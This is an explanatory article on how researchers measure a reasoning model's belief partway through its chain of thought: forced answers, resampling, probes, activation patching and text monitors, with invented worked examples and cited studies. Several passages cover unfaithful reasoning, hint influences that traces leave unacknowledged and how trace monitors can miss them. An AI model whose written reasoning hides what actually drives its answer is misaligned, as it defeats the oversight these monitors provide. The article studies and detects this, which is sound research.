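# What forced answers, resampling and activation patching reveal about a language model's current belief

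## What does it mean to ask what a model currently thinks?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. To find out what such a model thinks partway through, some researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. Others let it continue from the same point many times and count the answers it reaches. Others read or alter the numbers the network computes as it runs. Measurements from the same point often disagree, partly because the methods measure different things. Most of this research dates from 2025 and 2026 and covers models with public weights, working on questions with checkable answers.

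### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

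S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(0) is the user's question, S(k) is the text after k steps, M is the model, and ⊕ joins the new token to the end.

A reasoning model writes its output in two stages. It first writes a trace, also called a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens. It then writes a marker that closes the reasoning and a response to the user. The final answer is the answer the model gives when a trace runs to its natural end, whether or not that answer is correct. A prefix is the question plus the part of the trace up to a chosen point. Because the program picks tokens at random, a second run on the same question will usually produce a different trace and sometimes a different final answer. For this reason, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one trace is not enough to explain how a model reasons, since it is only one of many the model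 could have written.

The network passes each token of the input text through a stack of layers before it outputs probabilities. Every layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, at every token. These vectors are the model's activations, also called hidden states. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies a small open model with 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. The activations at one token also depend on the activations at earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention.

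A language model computes the same activations every time it is given the same prefix, and the caches that working systems keep only save time, as Levy and colleagues point out. An experimenter can therefore restart the model from one prefix a hundred times, and each restart begins from the same internal state.

The loop also explains why writing helps. Within one pass, information moves up through a fixed number of layers, so the network can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before it has to produce a token. For a longer calculation, it must write intermediate results into the text and use them on a later pass. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit as "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such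 as a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 sequential operations. The bound counts steps as small as adding two numbers, and it describes what the architecture permits, which may be far more than a trained model manages in practice. It still leaves plenty of room for short problems, so a model that needs its trace for a hard question may be able to answer an easy one before writing any of it.

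### Why the trace may not report the state behind the answer

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They would write down useful partial results to continue from, but they might do several calculations in their head for each word and use abbreviations that nobody else could follow, so the board would not be a full record of their reasoning.

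They make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term follows from the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes 42 needs the five numbers before it, but a reader who sees only those numbers cannot tell what procedure produced them. The program would work equally well if it added ten to every number it wrote and subtracted ten whenever it read one, so that the board showed 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52. This argument shows that private codes are possible, but it does not establish that real models use them.

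There is more direct evidence that a model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from how it actually did. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Claude gave this explanation after answering, so it is not quite the same as a reasoning trace, but the model produces both through the same token-by-token process.

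A passage in the trace can still influence the answer, because later tokens depend on it, even if it doesn't accurately describe the computation inside the network. Macar and colleagues distinguish this influence from accuracy.

### Why anyone wants a reading partway through

A reading is any measurement that researchers offer as evidence of what the model thinks at a prefix. Researchers can use readings to check whether the written reasoning drives the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the trace. In unfaithful reasoning, the information bypasses the trace, which may still look sensible. If a reading near the start already matches the final answer, the model may have bypassed the trace in this way. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning "performative"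 when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were not. Goodfire, the research company where several of them work, makes clear in its own summary, also titled *Reasoning Theater*, that the term does not imply deceit.

Another use of these readings is to detect influences that are missing from the trace. The usual test adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and checks whether the model switches to B. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classifies 10,506 answers that such hints influenced, and in 11.8% of them neither the trace nor the response acknowledged the hint. The text alone would not reveal the influence in those cases, but a series of readings along the trace might show the answer shifting towards B while the written reasons concern something else. Hidden influences matter for safety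 because developers read traces to look for misbehaviour.

The third use is saving money and time by stopping the model once further reasoning would not change its answer. To do this, a service must estimate the commitment point, the place in the trace after which a reading stops changing. Different readings can have different commitment points in the same trace, and relying on the wrong one can leave the service with a wrong answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) finds that stopping a model merely because its answer has held steady for a while prevents a correction much more often than it saves a right answer from a later mistake.

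### Five questions about one prefix

To find out what the model would answer now, researchers cut the trace at the end of the prefix x and add a forcing suffix, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". What the model writes next is its forced answer. F(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a when the suffix follows x, and F is the distribution over all possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues compute F directly from the model's scores for the letters A to D. On open-ended problems, *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) takes the most probable token at each step, which yields one answer rather than all of F. The suffix is often off-policy, meaning that the model would not plausibly have written it at that point, and its wording can change F.

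*What will it answer if it continues?* Here the experimenter adds nothing. The model continues freely from the prefix, many times over, and the experimenter counts the final answers, a procedure called resampling. R(a | x) is the probability that a free continuation from x ends in a:

R(a | x) = Σ P(z | x), summed over every continuation z that ends in the answer a.

R has to be estimated from a sample because nobody can list every continuation. If 90 of 100 sampled continuations end in a, the estimated probability of a is 0.9. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, compute a distribution of this kind at each token of a response. If the sampling settings are the same, the final answer of the original trace is one draw from R, so a trace can end in an answer that was improbable at its midpoint.

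*What can an observer decode from the activations?* The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. Researchers record activations from many traces, label each one, fit the classifier and test it on questions it has not seen. The choice of label determines what the probe measures. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) uses four labels at the same prefix: whether the model's current answer is correct, whether its final answer will be correct, whether a correct answer will appear at any later point, and whether the current answer matches the final one. If a probe predicts its label well, the activations contain usable information about that label, but the model may not use it.

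*What do those activations cause?* Researchers have to intervene to find out. In activation patching, they save an activation from one run, substitute it for the corresponding activation in another run, and observe what changes. If the model, prompt and decoding procedure stay the same, any difference in the output is an effect of the patch, as *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) notes of its own design. In steering, a related technique, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. Both techniques change the model's behaviour, but researchers need a further inference to conclude which answer the model favoured beforehand.

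*What answer, if any, appears in the text so far?* A person or a second language model acting as a monitor can judge this. Boppana and colleagues give their monitor the text so far and let it reply "N/A" if it does not yet indicate an answer. Without that option, the monitor might solve the problem itself and report its own solution as the first model's.

### An invented example: 17 × 24

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24. In its trace, the model splits the problem into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, and has just written "17 × 20 = 340". The remaining steps are 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. This example is made up, including the probabilities below.

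| Answer | F (forced to answer now) | R (free to continue) |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 408 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The model could plausibly give 340 as a forced answer because the suffix prompts it for a number just after it has written one. Dalton offers a similar explanation for wrong forced answers in the middle of long additions. Wang and Zhu report a problem on which the forced answer was 4, an intermediate value, while all eight free continuations reached the correct answer, 256.

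Both columns can be accurate. This imaginary model most often writes 340 when made to stop and answer, but nearly always reaches 408 when allowed to continue. It would be odd to conclude from F that the model believes 17 × 24 is 340, since it was about to add 68. But R does not show that 408 is already present somewhere in the network, because R would look the same if the model had not yet worked out the total and would reliably do so later.

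A probe might produce 68 or 408, depending on the label it was trained to predict. If the label was the next partial result, it could learn to predict 68. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) show in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* that something close to this is feasible. Their probes read the first digit of a sum from the activations at the equals sign just before it, including inside reasoning steps. Predicting 68 in our example is somewhat harder because the equals sign is still a few tokens away. If the label was the final answer, the probe could learn to predict 408, perhaps because the model computed the product when it first read the question.

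To test what the activations do, an experimenter could run the model on 17 × 34, where it writes "17 × 30 = 510" instead of "17 × 20 = 340", and copy the activations at 510 over those at 340 in the 17 × 24 run. The remaining step, 17 × 4 = 68, is the same in both problems. If the patched run ended in 578, which is 510 + 68, the copied activations would evidently carry the partial result that the later addition uses. If it still ended in 408, the result would be less informative, because the model might have recovered 340 from other tokens, or the patch might have missed the layers that matter.

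The text contains a plan and one partial result. A monitor that followed its instructions would reply "N/A", although a reader could predict the trace's answer by doing the multiplication.

### The word "belief"

Researchers use the word "belief" for several of these quantities. Bigelow and colleagues treat the certainty of their resampled distribution as the model's degree of belief. Boppana and colleagues use the word for what their probes recover from activations. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, beliefs are a probe's estimates of how likely the model is to be right, rather than of which answer it favours. Wang and Zhu write that models "know" answers early, but describe their measure of commitment as "not a claim about internal states".

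"Belief" is a useful provisional label for whatever researchers take a given reading to measure. In that sense, the imaginary model has one belief according to F and another according to R, without contradiction. Whether either is a belief in a stricter sense depends on one's philosophical account of belief.

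## What does a forced answer measure?

A forced answer is the simplest measurement to obtain, because the experimenter only has to edit the text the model continues from. It is harder to say what the answer is evidence of. Researchers first used forced answers to test whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning, and later to track what the model believes as it reasons.

### The procedure

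In the version that Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, the experimenter first lets the model answer the question normally, then saves the trace and splits it into sentences R₁ to Rₙ. For every i from 0 to n, they build a new input from the question, the first i sentences, the marker that closes the reasoning, and a forcing suffix. The model's answer to that input is Aᵢ, so A₀ is its answer with no written reasoning.

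The suffix depends on the task. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues instruct the model to answer in a fixed format and supply everything up to the letter, so the next token should be A, B, C or D. For numeric problems, the suffix opens the box where the model usually puts its result, and they use only questions whose answer is a single token. When the model has to pick a software tool, the suffix opens a tool call and stops just before the tool's name. A web search query is several words long, so they let the model finish it. They count two queries as the same answer if the vectors an encoder produces for them have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

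If the possible answers are known in advance, the experimenter can compute F in one pass from the probabilities of the options. For a prefix x and a suffix s,

F(a | x) = p(a | x, s) / Σ p(a′ | x, s), summed over every option a′.

*Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) adds the suffix "So, the answer is (" after every sentence and records the model's probability for each option letter. Written answers carry more information but are sometimes unusable. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tracks how models interpret the word "some" as they reason. In that study, 1,163 traces from one model gave an invalid answer at one or more cuts. The study drops these traces, so its results for that model cover only traces with a valid answer at every cut.

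Here is an invented sequence for a trace of seven sentences:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | D | D | D | D |

The answer changes three times, and the commitment point for this reading is sentence 4. The switch to B lasts only one sentence. Datta and colleagues call such changes "transient answer flips" and count about three per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. They filter out these flips by accepting a new answer only after it has held for k sentences in a row. With k = 2, the example becomes C up to sentence 4 and D from sentence 5, so the smoothing also delays the commitment point by one sentence.

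### From testing the text to reading belief

The method goes back to July 2023, when Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used truncation in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to look for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is already settled. They prompted a chat model with 175 billion parameters to think step by step, and its traces averaged four sentences. They collected 100 traces for each problem in eight multiple-choice tasks, cut each trace after each sentence in turn, and asked the model for the single most likely answer. Then they counted how often the shortened trace led to the same answer as the complete one.

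The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. How often the answer changed had little relation to whether reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the answer changed more often than on any task except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order on a second test, in which Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the trace and let the model continue.

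On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without reasoning. Results on addition problems fit this explanation, since answers with and without reasoning matched more often for larger models and for easier sums.

Lanham and colleagues drew conclusions about the text. If the answer stays the same when the rest of the trace is missing, the model did not need the rest to reach that answer. They noted that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning, and that even post-hoc reasoning might describe it accurately.

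*Chain-of-Probe* used the same cut a year later to detect "changes in the model's thought during reasoning". On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, several models favoured the same option at every cut in nearly half of the cases. These answers were more accurate than answers that changed, generally by more than 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to difficulty, because models tend to keep their first answer on easy questions and change it on hard ones. The small model LLaMA-2 7B never changed its answer on 51% of all questions, but on only 34.6% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. When reasoning did change an answer, it corrected more errors than it introduced.

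*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) tracked the probability of the eventual answer after each step, and in 2026 Datta and colleagues wrote about whether each token updates "the model's internal belief". The older use continues in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), which gives a trace a faithfulness score of 0 if the answer without reasoning matches the final one and 1 if it does not. The paper also warns that asking for "only the answer" may change how the model processes the question.

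If the model gives the same answer without the later text, the answer does not depend on that text. The newer use of forced answers, to show what the model believed at the cut, needs the stronger assumption that the model already favoured the answer and did not work it out in response to the suffix.

### How often and when the answer changes

Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives their results before smoothing.

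| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Range over all six set-ups | Mean changes per trace, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 50.3–67.9% | 3.59 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 8.0–31.2% | 7.15 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 53.5–88.4% | 0.85 |
| Choice of tool | 97.7% | 87.3–99.0% | 0.21 |

The paper's headline result is that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, averaged over the tasks. That average depends heavily on which tasks are included, because the model almost never changed its choice of tool but changed its numeric answer in four out of five traces.

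They also describe the changes as typically early, though in their figures the last one comes near the middle of the trace. With smoothed answers, 43% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning came after the last change on multiple-choice questions, and 52% on numeric ones. The last change can come much later on harder problems. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the unsmoothed answer changed an average of 14 times per trace, and only 16% of the reasoning came after the last change.

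In forecasting, a forced answer can be nearly as accurate as one given after reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model built to predict news events. The study forced an answer at a single point, before any reasoning, by giving the model an empty thinking block and opening the answer field. This answer matched the most common answer from ten ordinary runs on 67% of test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two further sets from a different news source. Free reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 percentage points. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning.

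A match of 67% is higher than it may look, because free runs often disagree with each other. For a smaller model from the same family, the most common answer's share of free runs fell from 66% to 30% as the experimenters made sampling more random. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins.

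That conclusion may not hold for other tasks. Each forecasting question came with retrieved news articles, and the smaller model was right on 86–94% of questions whose articles contained the answer, compared with 26–33% of the others. A model that can find a good candidate answer in its prompt has less to work out. By contrast, when Datta and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B to answer numeric problems before reasoning, its accuracy fell by 60 percentage points.

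### An answer to a changed input

A forced answer is model output, so researchers can read it directly instead of inferring it from activations. But the model is responding to the prefix plus a closing marker and a suffix, and that input did not occur in the original run.

The model also computes more after the cut. The suffix cannot change the activations at the prefix, but the network processes the suffix with access to the whole prefix before it answers. In those extra passes, it could work out something it had not computed by the cut. If the model had answered 408 when forced in the 17 × 24 example, this would show that it could reach 408 from the prefix with a little more computation, but not whether it already held 408 at the cut. *Chain-of-Probe* discards the suffix's activations after each reading, so the interruption does not affect the rest of the trace, but the reading itself still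 includes the extra computation.

Longer answers allow still more computation, because each answer token requires another forward pass. *OS-Pruner* (2026) finds that some models, when cut off very early, keep reasoning in the answer section. Opening a box for the result prevents this, and GPT-OSS-20B followed an instruction to give only the answer even without the box.

A forced answer can also depend on how the model reads its own text. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) placed a fixed piece of reasoning in the prompt and scrambled it, using eight model configurations and three datasets. Shuffling the sentences barely changed accuracy. Shuffling individual words lowered it substantially, but keeping runs of three words together recovered much of the loss. The models evidently took much of what they needed from short phrases, regardless of the argument's order.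 If the prefix already contains a phrase that gives the result, the forced answer may only show that the model can find that phrase.

A forced answer also does not always use all the information in the prefix. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gave truncated traces to a second model, Jev, which answered 64.8% of the questions correctly. The original model answered 56.4% correctly when forced to answer from the same prefixes. Jev may have used knowledge of its own, so the gap does not measure exactly how much information in the prefixes the original model left unused.

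### Scoring answers the model has not written

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give this kind of reading an exact definition. They choose a finite set of answers and list one or more wordings for each, such as "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". From any point in the response, they calculate the probability that the model would continue with each wording, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. S(a | x) is the logarithm of the total for answer a. For a yes-or-no question, the preference is

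δ(x) = S(yes | x) − S(no | x).

A positive δ favours yes. When Zhang and colleagues rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, the probability of yes becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)), so a δ of 2 corresponds to about 88%.

This is closely related to F. If both answers share the opening words s, then

P(s followed by a | x) = P(s | x) · P(a | x, s).

P(s | x) is the same for yes and no, so it cancels in the rescaling and leaves the forced-answer distribution with s as the suffix. That distribution therefore doesn't show how likely the model was to write s at that point. If the model had a one in a billion chance of continuing with "Verdict: yes" and a one in ten billion chance of continuing with "Verdict: no", δ would be about 2.3, which indicates a strong preference for yes even though the model was very unlikely to write either.

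In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. Zhang and colleagues say the model has committed at the first point where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 and never switches sides again before the verdict. Commitment came 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict in three versions of the task, and 31 tokens before it in a task that compared two sums. But in the fourth line of the parity template, the model already writes whether the total is even or odd, which the program that looks for the verdict ignores. Some of the lead may just be the distance between that line and the verdict. In a replication with stricter formatting, the lead shrank to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for parity and 13.7 for the comparison.

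The definition can also be applied only in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple rule for use during a run, which stopped once δ reached a magnitude of 2 and the last three readings had the same sign. On the parity tasks, the side it stopped on matched the eventual answer only 51–52% of the time, which is about chance. Rules they tuned on other traces in the replication matched it 90–100% of the time. They describe δ as a preference among specified wordings, "not a verbalizer-free belief".

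### Agreement and correctness

Researchers can compare a forced answer with the model's final answer or with the correct answer. Forced answers can match the final answer perfectly even when it is wrong. In the comparison task, Zhang and colleagues found eight traces in which the model committed to a wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before writing it.

The two scores can differ widely. In Datta and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the forced answer never changed in 39.2% of traces, but only 5.2% of answers were correct. Even if all the correct answers came from those unchanging traces, the forced answer must have been the same wrong one from beginning to end in at least 34% of all traces.

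Confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones either. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that a model for images and text gave to its own eventual answer on visual mathematics questions. This probability rose at a similar rate whether the answer was right or wrong. *Concise-9B* (2026) forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and found that 65–67% of the thinking in correct traces came after the answer had settled, compared with 59% in wrong ones. Its rule for comparing answers mixes the two standards, because it counts two answers as equal if both are correct or if both are wrong in the same way.

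Some studies measure only whether successive forced answers agree. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, they agreed in 679 of 684 traces, and in half of those the agreement came within the first tenth of the trace. The agreed answer was correct 27.5% of the time at that early stage, compared with 85.2% for the final answer when the same traces were left to finish.

### How four options inflate agreement

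On a question with four options, two random guesses match a quarter of the time. Suppose the model has settled on its final answer before reasoning in a share k of questions, and that on the rest its forced answer is an even guess. The expected agreement is then

k + (1 − k) / 4.

An observed agreement of 70% would mean that the model had settled on an answer to only 60% of the questions. Datta and colleagues took their multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that normally offers up to ten options, and kept only the correct option and three others. Having fewer options made the answers easier to compare but also made guesses more likely to agree.

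A preference for one letter makes the problem worse. If f(a) is how often the model picks letter a when forced and r(a) is how often it ends on a, then unrelated answers match at the rate Σ f(a) · r(a). Suppose the forced and final answers are each A 55% of the time and each other letter 15% of the time. Unrelated answers would then match 37% of the time, so an observed agreement of 70% would mean that only about 52% of questions were settled.

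Taking more readings along the trace does not solve this. Independent guesses would rarely agree across fifty cuts, but a model that habitually chooses A when uncertain would choose it at all fifty. If the model also falls back on A at the end, the whole sequence looks like an early decision. An experimenter can check for this by reordering the options and forcing an answer before any reasoning. A model that favours a letter will choose the same letter after the reordering, while one that favours an option's content will choose that option wherever it appears.

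A forced answer is less likely to match the final answer by luck when the model has to compose it than when it chooses from a list. *SPORK* (2026) predicted a model's tool calls from partial traces, including the exact arguments. The predictions were right 7.6% of the time before any reasoning, 61.0% after four-fifths of it and 97.5% at the end. Datta and colleagues found that models choosing a tool from a fixed list almost never changed their choice. Composing an answer usually takes more work than choosing one, and there are more possible answers, so these comparisons do not show how much of the difference comes from guessing.

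### Detecting an answer that came from a hint

An early match between the forced answer and the final answer can be useful even when it is no evidence that the answer is true. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, use early matches to look for answers that a model took from its prompt while its trace resembled ordinary problem solving. An earlier method, TRACE, cuts traces short and measures how soon the forced answer satisfies a verifier. Shen and colleagues need no verifier because they compare the forced answer with the model's own final answer.

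They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 50 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. It solved each problem twice, once normally and once with a line that stated the correct answer as a hint. They cut each trace every 30 tokens and sampled five forced answers at each cut. The latency is the fraction of the trace written when at least four of the five answers first match the model's final answer.

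The median latency was 0.73 without the hint and 0.03 with it. A randomly chosen unhinted trace would have a higher latency than a randomly chosen hinted one about 88% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUROC of 0.878). This figure rose to 93% among the 40 problems that the model solved correctly both times, so wrong answers alone don't explain the difference. In the four hinted runs that ended in a wrong answer, the early match usually disappeared. Shen and colleagues had originally expected honest reasoning to show reversals, in which the match to the final answer fell before rising again, but a measure of these reversals did barely better than chance.

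An easy problem can also produce an early match without any hint, so Shen and colleagues propose using latency to pick out traces for closer inspection. They also leave the hint in the prompt at every cut, so the model can copy the answer from there whatever its trace contains. To test whether the written reasoning alone is enough to produce the answer, an experimenter would have to remove the hint before forcing an answer.

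## What does resampling the rest of the reasoning measure?

Forcing an answer stops the model before it has finished reasoning. Resampling lets the model finish many times from the same prefix. It adds no suffix that could affect the answers, but they depend partly on reasoning the model had not yet done at the prefix.

### An average over continuations

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write R(a | x) as an average over every way the model might continue from the prefix x:

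R(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(a | x, c), summed over every possible remainder c of the reasoning.

P(c | x) is the probability that the model writes the remainder c, and P(a | x, c) is the probability that it then answers a. Runs without a readable answer count as a separate category, so the probabilities add up to 1.

R also depends on the sampling settings, especially the temperature, which controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. When Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for four models on arithmetic word problems, R spread over more answers and settled later. The activations at a given prefix are the same at any temperature, because temperature only affects how the program picks the next token. R therefore cannot measure the model's internal state alone.

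### Sampling error

With n continuations, the estimate of R(a | x) has a standard error of

√(R(1 − R) / n).

At R = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18 with 8 continuations, 0.125 with 16 and 0.05 with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this on real traces. For two questions, they sampled 1,000 continuations at each position, split them into equal subsets, and measured how much the subsets disagreed. The disagreement shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. They conclude that most of the jitter in a curve of R comes from sampling, and that the model is less sensitive to each word than the curve suggests.

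The difference in R between neighbouring sentences is noisier than either estimate of R. With 100 continuations from each sentence, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07. If R stayed at 0.5 throughout a trace of 144 sentences, chance alone would typically produce a jump of about 0.2 between at least one pair of neighbouring sentences.

### Why R cannot drift

Every continuation has to begin with some next sentence s, so we can group the continuations by that sentence:

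R(a | x) = Σ P(s | x) · R(a | x, s), summed over every possible s.

The right-hand side is the expected value of R after the next sentence. As long as the sampling settings stay the same, it equals R now.

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of writing a key sentence. It answers X 90% of the time after that sentence and 15% of the time after any alternative.

| Next sentence | Probability | R(X) afterwards | Probability × R(X) |
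|---|---|---|---|
| The key sentence | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Any alternative | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Expected value | | | 0.45 |

R(X) is therefore 0.45 before the sentence. It will either rise by 0.45 or fall by 0.30, and these changes average out to zero: 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their present holdings. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same condition to a model's predictions as its successive answers accumulate, and interprets meeting it as having a belief that "does not shift systematically". Those predictions could fail the condition, so meeting it would be informative. But R meets it by definition, even for a model that reasons at random, so the fact that R is a martingale is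 no evidence that the model has a coherent belief.

The property also limits how much R can change over a trace. If R(X) starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1, the squares of its changes add up to 0.25 on average, however many sentences the trace has. A single jump from 0.25 to 0.75 would contribute that much by itself. With 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences, sampling error can add up to about 0.7 to the sum, so a raw curve can fluctuate much more than R does.

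F does not follow this rule, because the model would hardly ever write the forcing suffix itself, so F is not an average over the same continuations. In the 17 × 24 example, F(408) was 0.30 just after the model had written "17 × 20 = 340". Nearly every continuation goes on to write 68 and then 408, after which the forced answer would almost certainly be 408. The rise in F(408) from 0.30 to nearly 1 is therefore predictable. Wang and Zhu call this kind of lag the detection-extraction gap. R(408) was already 0.95, because the resampled continuations include the remaining addition. R is a forecast of where the reasoning will end, and that outcome may depend partly on work the model has yet to do.

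### Curves that rise because of how researchers chose the traces

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study R for the correct answer, which they call the "potential". They prove that among traces that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. This is consistent with R having no expected drift, because that rule applies to the average over all traces, not just those that end correctly.

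In the example above, 45% of runs end in X. Of these, 0.36 / 0.45 = 80% contain the key sentence. Among the runs that end in X, the average value of R(X) after the next sentence is therefore

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75,

up from 0.45. Among the runs that end in something else, it falls to about 0.20. The average over all runs is still 0.45.

The calculation also holds if X is wrong. A rising average among correct traces is therefore weak evidence that reasoning generally brings a model closer to the truth, although Bachmann and colleagues interpret the rise as an accumulation of evidence.

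Individual curves are more informative. For correct traces on AIME 2024, with 128 continuations at each point, only 15–45% of the curves rose without ever falling, depending on the model. Some dropped sharply when the model pursued an approach that didn't work. Others stayed near zero until almost the end and then jumped, usually because the model had guessed. This happened in 20% of the curves for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and in none for Qwen3-32B. A theorem about averages allows such erratic curves, although Bachmann and colleagues describe them as going against theirs.

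They also point out that a step can be necessary without changing the potential. If a model always gets a long multiplication right, the potential is the same before and after the multiplication, even though the final answer depends on the product.

### Which sentences matter

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, June 2025) compared forced and resampled answers sentence by sentence. The study used ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. A second language model labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, or expressing doubt and backtracking.

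For the forced-answer measure, they cut the trace before and after each sentence and forced 100 answers at each cut. They compared the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a)),

which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. For the resampling measure, they ran 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence there. The new sentence often meant the same as the old one, and such runs reveal little about the old one's effect. They therefore kept only the runs in which the replacement had a different meaning, which they defined as a cosine similarity below 0.8 between vectors that represent the two sentences.

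Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and backtracking had the largest effect on resampled answers. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on the same problems.

A calculation puts a result into the text, where the model can use it if forced to answer immediately. But if the model was almost certain to do that calculation anyway, R already accounted for it and barely changes. By the averaging rule, R doesn't change at all after a sentence that had probability 1. A plan usually contains no result, so it gives the model little to use in a forced answer. It can still change R a lot, because it determines which calculations come next.

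In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In the correct trace, R for the right answer declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12. R then rises sharply at sentence 13, when the model starts converting the number to decimal, many sentences before 19 appears, but forced answers don't show this change.

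The filter can leave few runs to compare, especially when the sentence is a calculation, because the model tends to write the same one again. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten runs. The KL divergence cannot be negative, so noise tends to inflate it. This probably exaggerates the importance of calculations, yet they still scored below plans. The 20 traces are a small sample, and all came from problems on which the model's answer varied. On an easy problem, R might be close to 1 from the start, so no sentence could raise it much.

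The model's attention patterns partly support the resampling results. Some attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, focus on a few earlier sentences. Planning, backtracking and checking sentences received the most attention from these heads. The attention a sentence received correlated only modestly with the effect that resampling it had on later sentences (a rank correlation of 0.22).

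### Sentences that come back

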